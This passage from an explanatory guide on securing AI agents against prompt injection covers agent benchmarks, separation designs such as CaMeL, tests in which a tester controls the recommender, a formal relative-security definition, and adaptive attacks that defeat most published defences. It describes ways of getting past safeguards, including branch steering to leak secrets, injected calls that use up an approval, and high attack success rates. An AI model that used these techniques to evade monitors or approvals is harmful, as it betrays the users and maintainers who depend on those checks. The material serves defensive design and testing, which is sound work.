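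Li and colleagues' own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, all of which require replanning. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Li and colleagues judged none of the nine defences in their main comparison ready for practical use. Defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness, and Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. They also class 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user, so even a precise request may fail if the agent meets an obstacle that its plan didn't allow for.

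The opposing view is that most deployed tasks never needed this flexibility. An assistant that sorts invoices or labels issues repeats the same few steps, and its owners would usually see a new step as a fault. Branching plans can also cover more than one might expect. Foerster and colleagues say the branches in their computer-use plans tolerate faults well enough to close the gap in usefulness, although their isolated agent needed several attempts to complete just over half of its tasks.

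Neither benchmark shows how much flexibility real work requires, because AgentDojo's 6% and AgentDyn's 100% both reflect the tasks that researchers chose to include, not a sample of what people ask agents to do. The two positions also concern different products to some extent, since Xiang and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose agents and exclude those with predefined workflows. The case for flexibility is weak for triage, where labels, priorities and duplicates cover most of the work, and much stronger for an agent that debugs code or operates a desktop. The maintainers could check their own case by sorting a month of past issues into the three groups before they choose a design.

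Products seem to follow a similar division. GitHub Agentic Workflows and ConductorOne's access-request system both use separated designs and handle fairly well-defined jobs. More general agents such as OpenAI Codex, Anthropic's Computer Use and GitHub Copilot rely on human confirmation before consequential actions, according to Kolluri and colleagues. For example, Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor can use read-only tools freely but asks the user to approve other calls.

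These examples suggest that vendors have adopted separation mainly for narrow workflows and still depend on approval prompts elsewhere. But the examples cover only a few products, which may have protections that a short account of their prompts leaves out. A buyer should ask the vendor whether the model that chooses the actions ever reads untrusted text, and which actions the software would block even if a user approved them.

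## Testing whether the separation holds

Maintainers can test the separation by listing what the design should make impossible, giving a tester full control of the recommender, and checking whether anything on the list still happens. They learn more this way than by running known attacks against a finished assistant and counting the successes, which shows little about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

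### Writing down the claim

"Secure against prompt injection" is too vague to test. A useful claim names the actions and disclosures that no input can cause, and what prevents each one. The maintainers of the triage assistant might write this:

| No outsider's text can make the assistant | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Change source code | The program's token can't write code |
| Run a command | Neither the recommender nor the program has a shell |
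| Add an unlisted label | The program compares each label with the list |
| Change any issue except the one that started the run | The program takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event |
| Publish private data | The recommender receives only public text |

An action doesn't belong in this table if the only thing preventing it is a line in the prompt or a second model that looks for attacks. The maintainers can list it separately with other actions that the design makes less likely.

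They should also write down what they assume about the attacker, especially what the attacker can see. A claim about private data may hold against someone who sees only the labels on an issue and fail against someone who can also read the job's log.

### Putting a tester in the recommender's place

To test the claim, the maintainers replace the recommender with a small program that returns whatever the tester chooses. They connect it to the real actor and a copy of the repository, then compare every resulting change with the table. The tester doesn't need to find a working injection, because they already have full control of the recommender's output, which is the most an injection could achieve. The test never calls a model, so it is cheap and repeatable.

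Suppose the simplest version of the assistant sets any combination of 12 labels and one of four priorities. The recommender then has 2¹² × 4 = 16,384 valid outputs, few enough to test them all. The tester also needs to send invalid outputs, such as unknown labels, missing or repeated fields, values of the wrong type, and more requests than the limit allows. The program should refuse all of these without changing anything.

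If the recommender is an agent with tools of its own, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the tester should control those tools as well. A tester with a shell inside the agent's container can look for credentials and try to reach forbidden addresses or write to storage that other jobs read. Provos and colleagues similarly assumed that an attacker could control OpenSSH's unprivileged process.

The tester also has to follow each permitted action beyond its first effect. If a listed label starts an automatic release, the recommender can run a command, and the claim is false. The same is true if the assistant posts a public reply and another bot in the repository obeys commands in comments. The maintainers have to fix such failures before considering whether the remaining harms are acceptable.

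In the second version of the assistant, the program also posts a free-text reply once a maintainer has approved it. The tester can't try every possible reply, so the maintainers have to work out what the worst one would do. For this test they should assume a maintainer approves every reply, because reviewers in the studies of approval screens let many harmful requests through.

The table ranks what an attacker could still do in each version, starting with the most serious harm.

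| Remaining harm | Labels only | Labels and a public reply | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users dangerous advice in the project's name | No | Yes | Fixed wordings, and a maintainer who checks the rest |
| Hide another person's security report | Yes | Yes | A program that can raise priority but not lower it |
| Fill the urgent queue with false alarms | Yes | Yes | A limit for each account |
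| Give the attacker's own issue the wrong label | Yes | Yes | Maintainers can usually accept this |

The order is a judgement. Dangerous advice comes first because it can harm people outside the project, and maintainers can't undo what a reader has already done. A project that receives many security reports but has few readers might put the hidden report first. With either order, only the automatic reply can harm users directly, so the maintainers should ask whether it is worth having.

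The test is deliberately pessimistic: it assumes the attacker controls the recommender's output on every issue, including those that honest people wrote. If each model call reads only one new issue, an attacker can influence the output on an honest person's issue only by getting text into that issue. The maintainers can consider this limit when they rank the harms, but they should first know what happens without it.

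### Defining a leak by comparison

It is harder to write a claim about disclosures than about actions, because a useful assistant discloses some data on purpose. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell people when its owner is free. The traditional standard in computer security, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on secret data, and this assistant would fail it even if no attack succeeded. The owner could write a policy listing what the assistant may release, but would need a new one for every task.

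*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys untrusted text. The two are otherwise identical and run the same plan under the same monitor, the program that allows or refuses each tool call. Whatever the reference agent discloses is part of the task, and anything more that the tested agent discloses is caused by the injection.

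The definition of a leak uses two runs. Let *Sec* be the secrets in a run, *Act* the text the attacker supplies and *Obs* what the attacker sees. Runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ leak the difference between secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂ if:

*Sec*(*r*₁) = *s*₁, *Sec*(*r*₂) = *s*₂, *Act*(*r*₁) = *Act*(*r*₂) and *Obs*(*r*₁) ≠ *Obs*(*r*₂)

The attacker does the same thing both times but sees something different, so the difference must come from the secret. An agent is relatively secure if every pair of secrets it leaks this way is also one the reference agent leaks, possibly in response to a different message.

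Suppose the calendar assistant receives an email containing an injection that asks for the calendar, and the email isn't a meeting request. If the assistant obeys, it has been hijacked, but it is still relatively secure, since the sender could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the injection also asks for a password reset code and the assistant sends it, the assistant fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

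Dongol also gives an example that the basic definition handles badly. An agent lets outsiders guess a secret and tells them whether they are right, but an injection makes it send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two secrets, some guess would tell them apart. It fails a stricter version, uniform relative security, which fixes the reference agent's inputs without looking at the secrets. A buyer who reads that a product is "provably secure" should ask which definition its maker used.

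### Which defences pass

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents and checked the results in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The table gives some of the main verdicts.

| Defence | Can an injection add a leak? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sending tool before the agent first reads untrusted text | No | The monitor refuses every injected call |
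| Remove it after that text arrives | Yes | The model can send data in the interval |
| Ask the user to approve the next use of a tool | Yes | An injected call can use up the approval and send something else |
| Ask the user to approve the exact message | Only through timing | Nothing but the approved text can go out |
| Allow one message per run | Yes, unless the plan sends it before the agent reads untrusted text | An injected message can take the place of the planned one |
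| Use a planner and a quarantined model, without tags on data | Yes | The quarantined model can copy private notes into its answer |
| Add tags and refuse to send private values | Only if the attacker can see refused requests | The monitor also refuses the honest reply |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Yes, unless the model always complies | The marks don't restrict what the agent can do |

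Several of these verdicts depend on the order of events. For example, a lock on a tool works only if the plan applies it before the agent reads the email. The result for approvals supports the earlier advice to run exactly what the person approved.

Tags don't prevent leaks when a plan uses the quarantined model's answer to choose between two harmless messages. An injection can make that answer depend on private notes, so the attacker learns something about the notes from which message arrives, even though neither message contains private data. This is a form of branch steering. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to close this gap, but Dongol leaves it for future work.

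The strongest positive result is the fence theorem. An agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The theorem holds even if the attacker decides which text the model obeys and when, and even if the model computes the details of its call from secrets. But the fence also stops the planned use of those tools, so an agent that has to answer an email after reading it couldn't send the answer. This doesn't violate relative security, and neither does a monitor that refuses everything, so maintainers have to measure completed tasks separately.

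### What the proofs assume

The fence theorem covers injections that each make one call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover injections that the model obeys only if a secret has a particular value, tools whose answers depend on the request (such as a search engine that the attacker runs), or agents that choose every step as they go.

Dongol lists seven conditions that the software around the model has to meet:

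- a trusted program runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change a step;
- every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the monitor, one at a time;
- untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read;
- a refused request has no effect that the attacker can see;
- the attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps;
- a new session clears everything the model kept from earlier untrusted text;
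- the attacker can't write to any source that the system treats as trusted.

Maintainers can check each condition separately, and some fail in ordinary deployments. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers isn't a trusted source. A public repository may break the fourth condition if its job log shows what the program refused, and may break the fifth if the log shows when each step ran.

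The proofs also cover only leaks. A triage recommender that reads nothing private has no secrets to leak, so it meets the formal definition even though an attacker can still use it to bury a security report. The test with a fake recommender detects that harm.

Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, but Isabelle checked every proof, which makes Claude Code's involvement less worrying. People still have to check whether the definitions match what people mean by a leak and whether a real product meets the seven conditions, because Isabelle can't check either.

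### Defences that only make the model harder to fool

Other defences leave the agent's powers unchanged and try to stop the model from obeying malicious instructions in the input. Researchers have to test these defences by attacking them and measuring how often they fail, because if they simply assumed the model was compromised, the defences would fail at once. The measured failure rate depends heavily on how hard the researchers try to break them.

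*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against each defence. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed some text, scored how close it came to working, and used the best candidates to produce new ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. The first used calculations on the model's internal values. The second trained an attacking model through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for getting closer to the goal. In the third, a model rewrote the most promising texts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants.

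| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for each |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
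| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against the two prompting defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought the defences nearly perfect.

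Human competitors were even more effective than the automated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the competitors together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can't prove a defence robust and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed. They advise developers to try breaking their own defence by hand and to give outside testers full details of how it works.

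The percentages don't show which defence is best, because the researchers tested different defences in different ways. They also gave the attacker ample computing power and, for the detectors, the detector's own confidence score, which an outsider who plants text in an issue may never see. But weaker attackers have also succeeded. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes a small model trained to write attacks without access to the target's internals. The model had 260 attempts for each pair of user task and attacker's goal. It succeeded 21.88% of the time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, where fixed attacks never succeeded, and 11.49% of the time against GPT-5-nano, where fixed attacks succeeded at most 1.6% of the time.

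That is far below 96%, so an attacker's access and effort matter, although the two teams' tests also differed in other ways. Neither result counts against separation, because none of the twelve defences separates the model from its privileges. Nasr and colleagues have some stake in separation, as five of the fourteen also worked on CaMeL. They still recommend detectors as one layer of a defence, because detectors are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

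### Current success rates

Newer models resist injection better, but all the recent public results show some attacks succeeding. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

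Those models are no longer the newest. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from October 2026, in which GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection but 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second figure is the share of attacks that failed, nearly three in a hundred indirect attacks succeeded.

Independent results from Gray Swan followed in December. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, 94.3% of the time. A project that chooses its recommender on price alone could therefore end up with one that is far easier to compromise.

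These rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI tested its own model, the competition required attackers to hide the harm, and the December figures count success within 15 attacks instead of one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also reports a November competition with 24 models, in which 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts succeeded, but these headline rates combine prompt injection with other attacks.

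Tests also become less informative once models score too well on them. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have reached this point on the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses that it could fix before release. This seems a sensible response to the findings on adaptive attacks, though a model that withstands one trained attacker may still fall to another.

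### What a low rate is worth

The formula for repeated approval requests also applies to repeated attacks. If each attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
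| 8.5% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers who learn from failures become more likely to succeed, while resending text that the model reliably resists doesn't help. The calculation still shows why a seemingly negligible success rate doesn't justify claiming that attacks never succeed.

Low attack success rates still matter. Some tasks, such as debugging code from a stranger's report, can't be split into recommendation and action, so the model's resistance to attack may be most of the protection available. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average, compared with about 12 at 8.5%. If each attempt requires a new public issue, maintainers have a fair chance of noticing 200 of them and blocking the account.

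That advantage shrinks when the attacker has many targets. Someone who opens one issue in each of 1,000 projects that use the same assistant can expect about five successes at a 0.5% success rate, even though each project receives only one attempt. A maintainer should therefore choose a resistant model where possible, but judge the design by what happens when an attack succeeds. In the triage example, the result is a wrong label or a bad draft, while an attack on an agent with a release token could harm every user of the software.

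### Faults in the separating code

A sound design can still fail because of a bug in the actor. The tagging fault in CaMeL's interpreter and the login fault in GitHub's integrity filtering were both such bugs. In 2026 researchers also found bugs in coding agents' command validators, the code that decides which shell commands an agent may run without asking.

A fault like this is worse than an ordinary injection in that the code is deterministic, so an attack that works once may work every time. But maintainers can also reproduce the fault exactly, fix it and add a test that will catch it if it returns. They can't do that reliably with a model that sometimes follows injected instructions.

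The best protection is to give the separating code less to do. A program that checks a label against a list of 12 allowed labels takes a few lines, so a second person can read all of it. A validator for shell commands has to predict what the shell, a large program itself, will do with almost any text. If an agent only needs to run the project's tests, its developers can replace the shell with a tool that runs the tests and accepts no other command.

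The code should also refuse anything it doesn't recognise, and it should refuse to act when a check crashes or a needed record is missing. Testers can cause these failures on purpose, for example by making the list of permitted labels unavailable and checking that the program then adds no labels.

### What to retest after a change

Adding a tool can make a design insecure even if the tool is harmless by itself. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent that can only read email is secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent that can do both can leak a private account number. Removing a tool can also make a design insecure. If a plan deliberately sends some data to an outsider, an injection that reveals the same data adds no leak, but if the owner removes the planned route, the same injection does leak the data. Maintainers therefore have to retest the whole design after each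 change.

If the claim depends only on fixed code and permissions, it still holds when the provider replaces the model. However, the maintainers should measure again how often the model follows instructions from strangers and how often it makes mistakes without being attacked.

The checklist below applies to any new tool or permission. The right-hand column shows a worked example in which the maintainers consider letting the recommender search a private tracker of unfixed security flaws.

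| Check | Result for the private tracker |
|---|---|
| Does it bring in text that an outsider could have written? | Yes, if staff paste customers' emails into the tracker |
| Does it let the model read anything the public can't? | Yes, so "publish private data" no longer belongs in the claim as written |
| Can it be combined with an existing tool or output to cause harm? | Yes, because public labels could reveal which flaws are real |
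| Does another program react to the new action? | No, because searching changes nothing |
| Can outsiders see refusals, errors or timing? | Yes, if the job's log is public |
| Does the permission end before the model reads untrusted text? | No, because the assistant searches after reading the issue |
| Does any approval cover the exact request? | No, because nobody approves a search |
| Does a fake recommender still fail to break the claim? | No, because it can copy private data into the labels |
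| Does the separating code refuse when the new tool fails? | The maintainers have to test this by disconnecting the tracker |
| Who will check the claim again, and when? | A named maintainer, before the change goes live |
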